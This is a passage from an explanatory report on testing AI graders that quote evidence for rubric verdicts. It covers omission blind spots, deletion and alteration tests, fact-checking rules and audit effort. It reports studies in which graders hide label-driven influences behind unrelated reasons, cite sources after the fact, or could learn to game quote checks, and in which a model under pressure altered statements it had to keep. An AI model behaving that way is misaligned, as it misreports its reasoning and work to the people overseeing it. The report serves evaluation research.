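| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three graders were too generous at every level. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, more than half of each grader's scores were 3 or 4. The graders were better at spotting errors in the text. When Mittal and Arike replaced a step with one that didn't follow, the graders caught it 83% to 95% of the time, although they also rejected 10% to 30% of correct steps.

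The size of the overrating is uncertain because the reference scores come from a model, not from people. Skipping a step in a maths solution may also do little harm if a reader can easily fill it in. But the graders' scores were also a poor guide to which solutions were more complete. Their highest correlation with the reference ranking was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't fix the problem.

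### Specific questions work better than open ones

The clearest evidence on graders comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single planted error, and gave AI graders the consultation transcript along with one note. They measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the complete one, counting a tie as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Across eight versions of an ordinary grading prompt, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

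Rewording the prompt, combining eight answers and optimising the prompt automatically all failed to make these graders usable on single notes. Listing the facts in the transcript and asking about each one separately helped much more. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary prompt scored 0.57 on omissions. Adding a list of facts to the prompt, but still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. A method that gave a separate "present" or "absent" verdict for each fact on a similar list reached 0.79. More reasoning raised the ordinary prompt's score only to 0.67.

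A specific criterion such as "asks about medication" already specifies what to look for, and a grader that handles each criterion separately gives a separate verdict on it. A criterion like "leaves out nothing important" doesn't specify what to look for and covers every possible omission with one verdict, so the rubric's writer should replace it with a list of the important points.

The writer shouldn't rely on a model alone to make that list complete. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys with planted mistakes. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues point out that reviewers can challenge an item on the page but have to think of a missing one on their own.

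Even the better methods in the clinical study missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues' most sensitive method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. Another method, which flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing, flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. The omissions were planted, and according to *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of notes from three commercial products, developers would have to set new thresholds before using either method on real notes.

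Both methods did worst when the note repeated the deleted fact elsewhere. The method based on critical facts flagged none of 57 such notes. In 55 of the 61 cases the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Whether this counts as an error depends on the criterion. If a note mentions an allergy only in its closing remarks, it meets "mentions the allergy" but not "records the allergy in the allergy section". A rubric should specify the location if it matters.

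### What to ask for instead of a quote

A developer can replace the missing quote with another kind of evidence. The table compares four options for a "not met" verdict on "asks about medication". The nearest-passage example assumes that the reply also included "An aspirin may help".

| Evidence | Example | What an auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | "The reply never asks what the user takes" | Only the verdict itself, by reading the whole reply | It may just repeat the verdict |
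| Nearest passage, with an explanation | "An aspirin may help" names a drug but doesn't ask about the user's medication | Whether the passage exists and falls short | A better passage may be elsewhere |
| Independent search | Another model looks for a question about medication and returns a quote or "none found" | Any quote it returns | It may miss the same passage |
| List of sections searched | "Messages 1 to 12" | Whether the list covers the whole text | It doesn't show how carefully the grader read them |

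A written reason is easy to produce but adds little for an auditor. Quoting the passage that comes closest to meeting the criterion is more useful, especially if people might disagree about how strict the criterion should be. A doctor who reads "An aspirin may help" can see at once why the grader refused credit, and can overrule it if the criterion was meant to be looser.

An independent search is the strongest option because it looks for evidence against the verdict. If it returns a passage, the developer can run the quote check and the support check on it. A passage that passes both is a good reason to have a person review the verdict. Like a support checker, the searching model shouldn't see the grader's verdict.

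Fox and colleagues' longer method includes a step like this. It searches again for each fact that the first check marked as absent, and any passage it finds has to pass a quote check. The extra search seems cheap. The whole method cost $0.45 per note, and 90% of that went on extracting the facts and grading their importance, which leaves about $0.045 for the first check and the extra search together.

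Models wrongly report information as missing often enough to justify a second search. Fox and colleagues say that in the companion study, only 6.1% of the omissions models initially reported passed verification, compared with 24.6% of reported fabrications and 32.2% of reported wrong doses. The researchers examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that about a quarter had been rejected because the information was elsewhere in the note. An earlier sample of 15 had no such cases, so the share is uncertain.

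A verdict of "none found" is only as reliable as the search that produced it. A developer can estimate how often the search fails by adding a suitable sentence, such as "Are you taking any medication?", to copies of texts that lack one. If the search finds 95 of 100 planted sentences, it misses about 5% of passages that are as easy to recognise. Some planted sentences should be indirect, such as "Tell me what you take each day", because real texts won't always repeat the rubric's words.

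A list of searched sections matters most for long transcripts that the software splits into several requests. The software should make this list itself from its record of the text it sent, because a grader could write "all sections" without having received them. The record can show that a request failed or that the end of a transcript never reached the grader.

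## Testing whether the verdict depended on the quote

A quote can pass both the quote check and the support check without having influenced the verdict. The grader may have based its verdict on the reply's confident tone and searched for a suitable sentence only when the prompt asked for evidence.

### When the cause of a verdict matters

The cause of a verdict matters mainly because graded texts change over time. An auditor who checks a random sample of verdicts gets a fair estimate of the grader's accuracy on similar texts, however the grader reached those verdicts. But suppose the grader rewards length, and the longer replies in the sample happen to be the better ones. Its verdicts will be mostly right and its quotes will look sound. If a developer then trains a chatbot on the grader's scores, the chatbot may learn to write longer replies that are no better, and the audit would not have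 revealed this risk.

When one passage can settle a criterion, a sound justification is still enough for someone auditing a single verdict, just as a proof is valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. But no quote can fully justify a flattery rating out of 10, so the auditor has to trust the grader's judgement, and it matters again what influenced that judgement.

The order in which a grader writes its quote and verdict helps show whether the verdict depended on the quote. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had models say whether a program met its requirements before explaining why. A model writes from start to finish, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have produced it. The passage in the graded text still could have, because the model read it before answering. Asking for the quote first lets the written quote influence the verdict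 but doesn't guarantee that it will. The fact-checking models in Xu's study often listed evidence against a verdict and then gave that verdict anyway.

### Deleting, keeping and altering the passage

An auditor can test dependence by changing the graded text and grading it again. There are three basic versions:

- **Deletion:** remove the quoted passage. If the verdict depended on it, the verdict should change.
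- **Retention:** remove everything except the quoted passage. If the passage was enough for the verdict, the verdict should stay the same.
- **Alteration:** edit the passage so that the correct verdict changes. A grader that relies on the passage should change its verdict too.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the first two into standard measures for models that classify texts and mark their evidence. Let p(V | text) be the probability that the model gives to its original verdict V when it reads a text. Then

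`comprehensiveness = p(V | full text) − p(V | text without the quote)`

`sufficiency = p(V | full text) − p(V | quote alone)`

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the quote made the model much less confident, while a negative score means that removing it made the model more confident. For sufficiency, lower scores are better, because they mean that the model was nearly as confident with the quote alone as with the full input.

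Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. A developer can estimate them by grading each of the three versions 20 times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the grader gives the original verdict. That takes 60 requests per verdict, so it's only practical for a sample of verdicts.

The next table uses invented numbers for a "met" verdict on the ambulance criterion. In the last row, a label naming a cardiologist as the author stays in the prompt throughout.

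| What the grader relies on | Full reply | Without the quote | Quote alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Without any ambulance advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quoted sentence | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The advice, which the reply gives twice | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The cardiologist label | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

One of the last two graders has read the advice and the other has ignored it. The two measures don't distinguish them, but removing every passage that gives the advice does.

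A verdict can score well on both measures and still be wrong. In the chest-pain example, the grader penalizes the reply on the grounds that it advises waiting, and quotes "you can wait until morning". Deleting those words would probably remove the penalty, and keeping only those words would preserve it. The verdict depends on the quote, but the grader has misread it, so these tests can't replace a check that the quote supports the verdict.

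### Why deletion can mislead

A quote looks less important than it was when the text repeats its evidence elsewhere, as in the table's second row. DeYoung and colleagues found that the passages people had marked in their data were enough to justify the answer, but that other passages would often have done just as well. For some datasets, they paid for new annotation that marked all the evidence. A developer can approximate this by having a second model search for other passages that meet the criterion, and then deleting them all together.

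Deletion can also make a quote look more important than it was, because the remaining text may no longer make sense. If someone deletes "Some websites say you can wait until morning" from the chest-pain reply, the next words are "but that is unsafe", and "that" now seems to refer to calling an ambulance. A grader might change its verdict because of this new meaning. Replacing the passage with a neutral sentence of similar length usually disrupts the surrounding text less.

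An auditor also needs to know how much the verdict changes after an irrelevant deletion. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that deleting words picked by the best of their three selection methods lowered the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.06. For a grader, the equivalent control is to delete another passage as long as the quote. Rerunning the unchanged text is also worthwhile, because verdicts can vary without any deletion. Anichkov and colleagues cite a study in which identical runs of one grader disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs, even with randomness switched off.

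Developers shouldn't train a grader to do well on these measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise the scores without improving the model's performance on its task. On one dataset of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The method works because a text with pieces missing looks different from an ordinary one, so the model can respond to the gaps themselves.

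Altering the quote avoids some of these problems because the edited text can still read naturally. Changing the ambulance sentence to "There is no need to call an ambulance, even if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes" reverses the correct verdict without leaving a gap, though the reply will contradict itself if it repeats the original advice elsewhere. Alteration also works when the verdict is that something is missing from the reply and there is no quote to delete. The developer can add the missing question to the reply and check whether the verdict changes to "met".

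### Changing the labels and keeping the texts

None of the studies here deleted the passages a grader had quoted and then graded the text again, so the evidence on graders is indirect. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether verdicts depend on something other than the texts. Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better. Two people reviewed 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

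The researchers then labelled the first summary in each pair as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program. The ordinary prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short explanation. The graders chose the first summary in 46% to 55% of pairs without the labels and in 75% to 100% of pairs with them.

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it is uncertain why. A preference for language models would explain the previous result, but it should also have reversed the graders' choices when the researchers swapped the labels. The graders still chose the same summary in 75% to 100% of pairs. A separate table in the study shows a shift in the other direction.

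Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. These figures are hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this scale, and two comments on the same summaries should be closer than that. If the figures are right, the verdicts probably didn't rest on the stated reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gives better evidence that stated reasons leave out real influences. It found that graders rarely mentioned irrelevant cues, even when swapping those cues sharply changed their verdicts. The graders in *The Silent Judge* also didn't mention the author labels, and usually credited the quality of the content instead.

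One possible remedy is to have the grader write down its evidence before scoring. In a second prompt, Tapwal and colleagues had the graders write notes with supporting quotes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then score the summaries from those notes alone. With labels present, the graders called 82% to 93% of the pairs ties and split the rest almost evenly. A third prompt named the same four criteria but didn't require the notes to be finished before scoring, and it gave little protection against the labels. Under that prompt, the graders called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties without labels, but only 8% to 22% with them.

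Quoting first therefore seems to reduce the influence of labels, at least for these small models. But the test was easy for this prompt, because a grader that calls nearly everything a tie will do well when nearly every pair is a tie. The study has no confidence intervals and covers only summaries. It also doesn't show that the final scores depended on the quotes. Testing that would require removing a quote from the notes and scoring again.

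### Citations that fit a finished answer

Research on question-answering models has tested more directly whether a citation points to the source the model used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was available to the model, supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. They call it post-rationalisation when a model already has its answer and then looks for a document that fits.

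They tested Command R+, a model designed to answer questions from retrieved documents, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

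The bare phrase adds no information, so a model that cites its real source should not cite the altered document. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if the researchers had picked it at random.

The 57% measures how often planted words attracted a citation, in one model and in documents that the researchers had altered. It is not the share of ordinary citations that a model adds after the fact.

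A later replication, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), found much lower rates with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers planted four words from the model's answer in a relevant passage it had not cited. The model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead.

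Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cites each passage when nobody has planted anything. This exposed a flaw in counting passages that the model had already cited for something else. Without planted words, the model cited 100% of these passages somewhere in its answer, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen them for being cited. With planted words it cited 79% to 90%, so that high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the relevant claim, the rate was 11% to 20%. The 55% from Wallat and colleagues may have the same problem.

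The gap between 57% and 14% could come from the model, the choice of documents or the way of counting. Even the 14% is open to interpretation, because the passage really does contain the words the researchers planted. A model that cites that passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how often it explains the result.

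Prior knowledge is less likely to cause post-rationalisation in graders than in models that answer questions. An answering model may know from its training which penguin is the largest and not need a document, but a grader has to read a chatbot's reply to know what is in it. The grader could still judge the reply on a general impression and then quote the sentence whose wording is closest to the criterion. To test for this, a developer could add an irrelevant sentence that shares the criterion's words, such as "Our leaflet *When to Call an Ambulance* has a new cover". If the grader starts quoting that sentence, it is choosing quotes by their wording, even if its verdict is correct.

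Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably more faithful in its citations than the original model, and one was slightly worse. Training a grader to match human verdicts may also fail to make its quotes more faithful, because it doesn't reward the grader for quoting the passage it relied on.

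### Changing the answer or the rule

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports an alteration test that replaced the whole answer instead of one passage. For each of 500 medical conversations with one criterion each, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged each answer separately. It gave the expected verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs, the same verdict on both in 44.4%, and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%.

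A grader that tossed a coin for each answer would get both answers in a pair right 25% of the time, so this grader was not much better than chance. The real figure may be higher, because a small model wrote the answers and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but accept that such answers, along with ambiguous criteria, may explain part of the result. The grader is also far weaker than current models.

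The same study reversed the criterion's meaning and kept the answer the same. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. In most of the other cases, the grader marked the answer as meeting neither the criterion nor its opposite, which suggests that it tends to give negative verdicts.

The larger grader in TenetBench did much better in the clause-swap test by Anichkov and colleagues. When the original clause was replaced with one from another profession's code, the grader changed 91.3% of its 300 violation verdicts to "not violated" (95% interval: 87.6% to 94.0%). The researchers had set the pass mark at 80% before this part of the test. The grader had found a violation in all 300 answers under the original clause, so a habit of answering "not violated" can't explain the result.

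The test may still have been easy, because a grader that sees a clause for auditors next to a request from a nurse could notice the mismatch and answer "not violated" without rereading the nurse's text. Another clause from the same code is harder to dismiss, and when one was substituted, the verdict changed in only 68.7% of cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts were probably right, since a person who read 30 of these pairs found that the new clause also applied in 9. When the new clause came from another profession, it applied in 0 of 30 pairs.

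The researchers also didn't test the opposite change, where an answer that complies with one clause is graded against a clause it breaks. Because the answer stayed the same throughout, the 91.3% shows that the verdicts depended on the rule but doesn't show whether they depended on the quoted passage.

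## Whether requiring and checking quotes makes verdicts more accurate

Quotes could make verdicts more accurate in two ways. A grader that has to find a passage may read the text more carefully before it decides. And if the quote fails a check, the developer can have the text graded again, or can withdraw or reverse the verdict. The evidence on whether asking for quotes helps is weak but mostly positive. Acting on failed checks can make verdicts more or less accurate, depending on how many of the affected verdicts were wrong.

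### Grading with quotes in RULERS

RULERS, the grading system that Hong and colleagues built, uses quotes as one part of a longer procedure:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a fixed specification with a few traits to score, 20 checklist items and a rule about the evidence each item needs. The software locks this version and uses it for every text.
2. The software splits the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs.
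3. The grader rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and gives evidence of the required type.
4. Code tests whether each quote is in the sentence or paragraph that the grader cited.
5. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the results into a final score.

The evidence rules are sensible for criteria that no single passage can settle. A claim or a spelling mistake needs a quote from one sentence, and the development of an argument needs a passage from a paragraph. For tone or overall flow, the grader writes a short statement about the whole text and adds sample passages. If an item is too subjective for any of these, the grader lowers its confidence or marks the item for a person to review. In the worked example, an essay urging readers to join a volunteer programme, the grader quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime" to show that the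 spelling was imperfect. The quote supports that verdict because the grader kept the misspelling.

The score for a trait comes from its item ratings. If five items get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10, which becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

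`QWK = 1 − Σ w(i, j) · O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) · E(i, j)`

`w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (U − L)²`

Here O(i, j) is the share of texts that got score i from the grader and j from people, E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, and L and U are the lowest and highest possible scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

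The researchers tested what the quotes contributed by running RULERS with the checklist and calibration but without quoting and checking. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The table gives the QWK with its standard error.

| Graded texts | With quotes and checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |
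| Summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| Text generated from structured data (WebNLG) | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |

Agreement fell on all four sets of texts, but none of the falls is clearly larger than chance alone could produce. If we treat the two versions as independent, the fall on WebNLG is about 1.2 standard errors and the others are about 0.6 or 0.7. The average fall across all four sets is about 1.6 times its own standard error, short of the usual threshold of 2. Both versions graded the same kinds of text, so comparing them text by text might give a firmer answer. The standard error for the argumentative essays is seven times larger without quotes than with them, which would normally suggest a much smaller sample.

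The quotes explain only a small part of RULERS' advantage over simpler grading. When GPT-4o-mini scored the argumentative essays directly, with the same calibration afterwards, its QWK was 0.541. RULERS without quotes reached 0.683, so about 85% of the improvement came from other parts of the system.

Because the researchers removed quoting and checking together, the test can't separate their effects. The checks may have had very little effect. In the worked example, all eight pieces of evidence passed. The calibration used eight numbers, including the essay's length but not the count of failed quotes, although the paper elsewhere lists that count among the inputs. Nagl separately objects that fitting a grader to human scores, as this kind of calibration does, changes the grading standard itself. In an exam, the examiner would have to review and adopt the new standard.

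### Does asking for evidence change the verdict?

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides the most direct test of asking for evidence. An AI grader compared 166 answers with the source passages behind them and reported any errors. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each reported error, the grader made 2.88 mistaken reports per error-free answer instead of 3.36. The share of real errors it found fell by only half a percentage point.

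This suggests that a grader makes fewer unfounded complaints if it has to point to evidence for each one. But the researchers introduced the numbers and the citations at the same time, so the numbers alone may have helped. The citations also pointed to the source, whereas a rubric grader's quotes would point to the graded answer.

Asking the grader to write more can also lower its accuracy. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, the grader restated the source material before judging summaries of it, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%. The restatements were mostly faithful, so copying errors don't explain the loss. Restating the rubric at similar length lowered accuracy even more, which suggests that the extra text itself may have been a distraction. A short quote adds much less text, but these results are a reason not to request long lists of evidence for every criterion.

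Writing evidence down also doesn't guarantee it will influence the verdict. In Xu's study, fact-checking models listed counterevidence and then gave verdicts that went against it. No study here compares a rubric grader's accuracy with and without a simple request for one quote, so a developer should run that comparison before assuming quotes are harmless.

Even very reliable evidence may not make a grader more accurate if the grader only reads it. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, tested this with a proof checker, software that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. An AI grader judged whether formal statements matched their informal versions. Adding evidence from the proof checker to its prompt, such as counterexamples,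 barely changed its accuracy, which went from 84.5% to 84.0%. The grader had already flagged most of the statements that the evidence counted against.

### Choosing a response to a failed check

When a quote fails the check, the developer can grade again, withdraw the verdict, send it to a person or reverse it. The next table compares these responses using invented numbers. A grader gives 1,000 met or not-met verdicts, of which 900 are right. Sixty verdicts have a quote that fails, and 20 of those are wrong.

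| Response to the 60 failures | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the verdicts | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Reverse them all | 880 | 120 | 0 |
| Withdraw them all | 860 | 80 | 60 |
| Grade again, correcting 8 verdicts and spoiling 2 | 906 | 94 | 0 |
| Send them to a person who decides them all correctly | 920 | 80 | 0 |

In this example a verdict with a failed quote is more than three times as likely to be wrong as the average verdict. Reversing them still makes the grader worse, because two-thirds of them were right. If n verdicts fail and a share w of them are wrong, reversing them all changes the number of right verdicts by

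`n × (2w − 1)`

which is positive only if more than half were wrong. That is unlikely for a check that rejects quotes over missing asterisks, and it is far from certain even for invented quotes. A grader may invent a sentence about going to hospital while the reply contains another sentence that meets the criterion.

Withdrawing the verdicts raises accuracy among the rest, here from 90% to 91.5%, but leaves 60 criteria without a decision. Escalation gives the best result in the table because the reviewer is assumed to be perfect, and it takes that reviewer's time.

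Whether grading again helps probably depends on what the developer tells the grader. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar step by having models revise their answers to requests whose requirements a program could check. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. This rose to 90% when the model received an exact list of the failures, and to 87% when it was told only to revise. When the feedback came from a grader that hadn't seen the requirements, the share fell to 70%, mainly because the model damaged parts that had been correct.

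A quote check can give exact feedback, such as "these words are not in the reply". A support check makes more mistakes, so its feedback could lead a grader to change a correct verdict. With a support check, it is probably safer to grade again without showing the grader that feedback.

Nagl's rule for exams is that a failed quote is an error by the grading system, and the candidate must never lose points for it. The failure should instead lead to another run, an abstention or a decision by the examiner. If code changed the verdict to "not met" because the grader had dropped two asterisks when copying the ambulance quote from the chest-pain reply, the chatbot would unfairly lose credit for the grader's copying error.

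The rule doesn't apply when the graded text's own citations are bad. Tran and colleagues built a grader that scored reports only by whether the documents they cited supported their sentences. Its ranking of the reporting systems was closer to the human ranking than that of any other grader submitted to the competition (Kendall's tau of 0.56, where 1 means the same order). Lowering a score for a bad citation is reasonable there because the system being graded wrote the citation.

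Reversing verdicts would also bias the scores. For most criteria, a "met" verdict has a quote and a "not met" verdict has none, so a failed quote can take credit away but never add any. Escalation has a milder version of this problem, since the reviewer sees credit the grader gave too easily but not credit it wrongly refused. Nagl's broader list of cases for the examiner includes zeroed credits, contradictions within the answer and grades near the pass mark, however confident the grader was.

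### Replacing verdicts with "not enough information"

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured what happens when code withdraws verdicts automatically. Their fact-checking model, which has 9 billion parameters, read a claim with up to eight passages of evidence. It returned a verdict, said whether each passage supported or refuted the claim, and estimated how much of the claim the evidence covered. Code then applied four rules:

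- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the model itself marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A "supported" verdict needs evidence that covers the whole claim, according to the model.
- Passages on both sides require the verdict "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- If the claim reports what someone said, a second request to the model checks the speaker, the statement and its date.

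If a verdict broke a rule, the code replaced it with "not enough information". These rules test whether the model's verdict is consistent with its own account of the evidence. They are closer to a support check than a quote check, because they don't check quotes word for word.

The researchers applied the rules to 293 claims whose evidence was easy to find. The table shows what happened to the replaced verdicts. The rule about coverage never applied.

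| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Right before | Wrong before, right after | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicting evidence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reported statements | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Overall, the number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. On the 100 real-world claims it fell from 71 to 65, and coverage fell even more because the code withdrew 18 verdicts. The system's final answer was "not enough information" for 30 of the 100 claims, but only six of those 30 had that label in the dataset.

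The rules did find weak verdicts. Of the 24 that they replaced, 14 (58%) had been wrong, compared with about 24% of all the model's verdicts. Setting those 24 aside as undecided raises accuracy from 76% on all verdicts to 80% on the rest. The rules would therefore have been more useful for choosing which verdicts to review than for replacing them.

The rule about reported statements caused most of the damage. Single words could trigger it, so the code treated "states" in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb and searched for a speaker. A developer who recorded results only for the whole set could easily miss this flaw in one rule.

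Sometimes it would have been better to correct the verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model reasoned that the evidence refuted this and marked the passage as refuting it, but then gave the verdict "supported". The code detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five cases like this, following the model's marks on the passages would have given the right verdict.

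That repair doesn't work for every model, so a rule tuned on one grader can fail on another. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence to ten models and found 27 mismatches of this kind. Following the marks would have been right in all 14 cases from the three Qwen models, but in only 5 of the 13 from the others. Depending on the model, applying all the rules except the one about reported statements produced anywhere from four more correct verdicts to 15 fewer. The model that lost 15 often gave "supported" verdicts while reporting low coverage, so the coverage rule kept withdrawing them.

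The researchers had used these claims while developing their system, so the exact figures may not carry over to new claims. Some losses also reflect different standards, because the dataset's annotators accepted inferences that the rules or the models rejected.

### Letting checked evidence overturn a verdict

The same team, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), also tested a procedure in which quotes could overturn a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* used 300 real-world claims with prepared evidence. In two requests, a model proposed quotes for or against the claim, and code checked whether each quote was in the evidence. In another request, the model judged what each quote showed without being told which side it was meant to support. Code then worked out a verdict from the quotes that passed, or gave none if no quote did.

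The table shows the results with the same 9-billion-parameter model in every role.

| Method | Right verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One ordinary reading | 186 |
| Quote procedure alone | 164 |
| One reading, overturned whenever the quote procedure reaches a different verdict | 195 |
| Majority of five readings | 196 |

The quote procedure did badly on its own because it gave no verdict on 132 claims. It worked better as a correction to the ordinary reading, where it fixed 16 wrong verdicts and made 7 right ones wrong. This raised accuracy by 3 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 6). Asking the model five times and taking the majority verdict did just as well with a similar amount of computation, so the reason to prefer checked quotes for this model would be the record they leave for a reviewer.

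Other combinations of models started lower and gained up to 10 points. The best one raised a larger, more hesitant model from 156 correct verdicts to 186, which the smaller model had reached in a single reading. Across all the combinations, the procedure overturned about 4 or 5 of every 100 initially correct verdicts.

A genuine quote could also overturn a verdict for a bad reason. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the researchers supplied only passages about other subjects. The model quoted one that mentioned "a prank website called React 365" as a refutation. The code found the quote in the passage, and the quote also passed the second reading. Without any of the evidence that annotators had collected for the 300 claims, the procedure still reached a verdict on 38. Most of those verdicts matched the dataset's labels, so some of the passages may have been relevant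 by chance.

A verdict can improve even when its evidence is poor. In an earlier test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the quote procedure corrected three verdicts, but when the researchers read the reasoning behind the corrections, they found it unsound in two cases. Judged by accuracy alone, all three would count as successes.

In *ProofPatch*, Che and colleagues used a safer veto. They let the proof checker's evidence overrule the AI grader only if the software found a counterexample or showed that a statement's assumptions contradicted each other. The veto changed seven verdicts and improved five of them, raising accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. According to the human labels, this evidence was right about 45 of the 47 statements it flagged. The labels may be wrong about the other two, because both statements are false when n = 0.

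Such strong evidence is rare, though, and exposed only about 5% of the statements that failed to match their informal versions. A failed quote is much weaker evidence, because it shows that the grader's support for a verdict is faulty, not that the verdict is false. In rubric grading, the closest equivalent to the stronger evidence is a sound quote for the opposite verdict, such as a quote containing a question about medication when the grader had reported that question missing.

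### Training a grader to pass the checks

A developer might train a grader to avoid failed quotes by rewarding it whenever a check passes. This is risky if the reward ignores whether the verdict was right. The grader could learn to choose short quotes that are likely to pass, or to answer "not met" more often because that verdict usually needs no quote. Either habit would raise the pass rate, and the second would also lower the scores the grader gives, without any obvious fault in the evidence.

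The closest evidence comes from work on selecting answers and tuning prompts. When Gao and colleagues kept only the answer with the best citation score out of four, human ratings of the citations rose by about half as much as the automatic score did. Nagl reports that prompts tuned on a lenient grader worked better elsewhere than prompts tuned on a strict one, which fitted that grader too closely.

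Che and colleagues asked a model to prove mathematical statements that they had altered, usually making them false. With the ordinary prompt, the model returned the file unchanged in 78 of 100 runs. With a prompt that forbade giving up, it did so in only 25, while the number of files with errors that stopped them from running rose from 6 to 55. In another 5 runs with the first prompt and 8 with the second, the model left a proof unfinished or changed a statement that it had to keep, and the software rejected the result each time.

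A grader that must quote something for every verdict could react similarly. Training should therefore reward agreement with human verdicts as well as sound quotes, and accept "no passage found" as an answer. The developer should also compare the share of "not met" verdicts on human-graded texts before and after training.

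## How much human auditing the checks save

An auditor who can't read every verdict can start with those that failed a quote check or a support check. The time saved depends on how many verdicts fail and how long each takes to read, but a short list is useful only if it contains many of the grader's mistakes. No published study appears to have timed people auditing an AI grader with and without quote checks, so estimates have to combine counts of failed quotes with reading times from other work.

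### Formulas for audit effort

Audit effort is the number of minutes people spend reading verdicts and the texts behind them. Suppose a grader gives N verdicts and the checks flag a share f of them. The auditor reads all the flagged verdicts, at t_f minutes each, and a random share s of those that passed, at t_p minutes each. Then

`effort = N × [f × t_f + (1 − f) × s × t_p]`

Let w be the share of flagged verdicts that turn out to be wrong, and r the share of wrong verdicts in the random sample of passes. The sample gives an estimate of the error rate left among the verdicts that passed:

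`r = wrong verdicts in the sample / verdicts in the sample`

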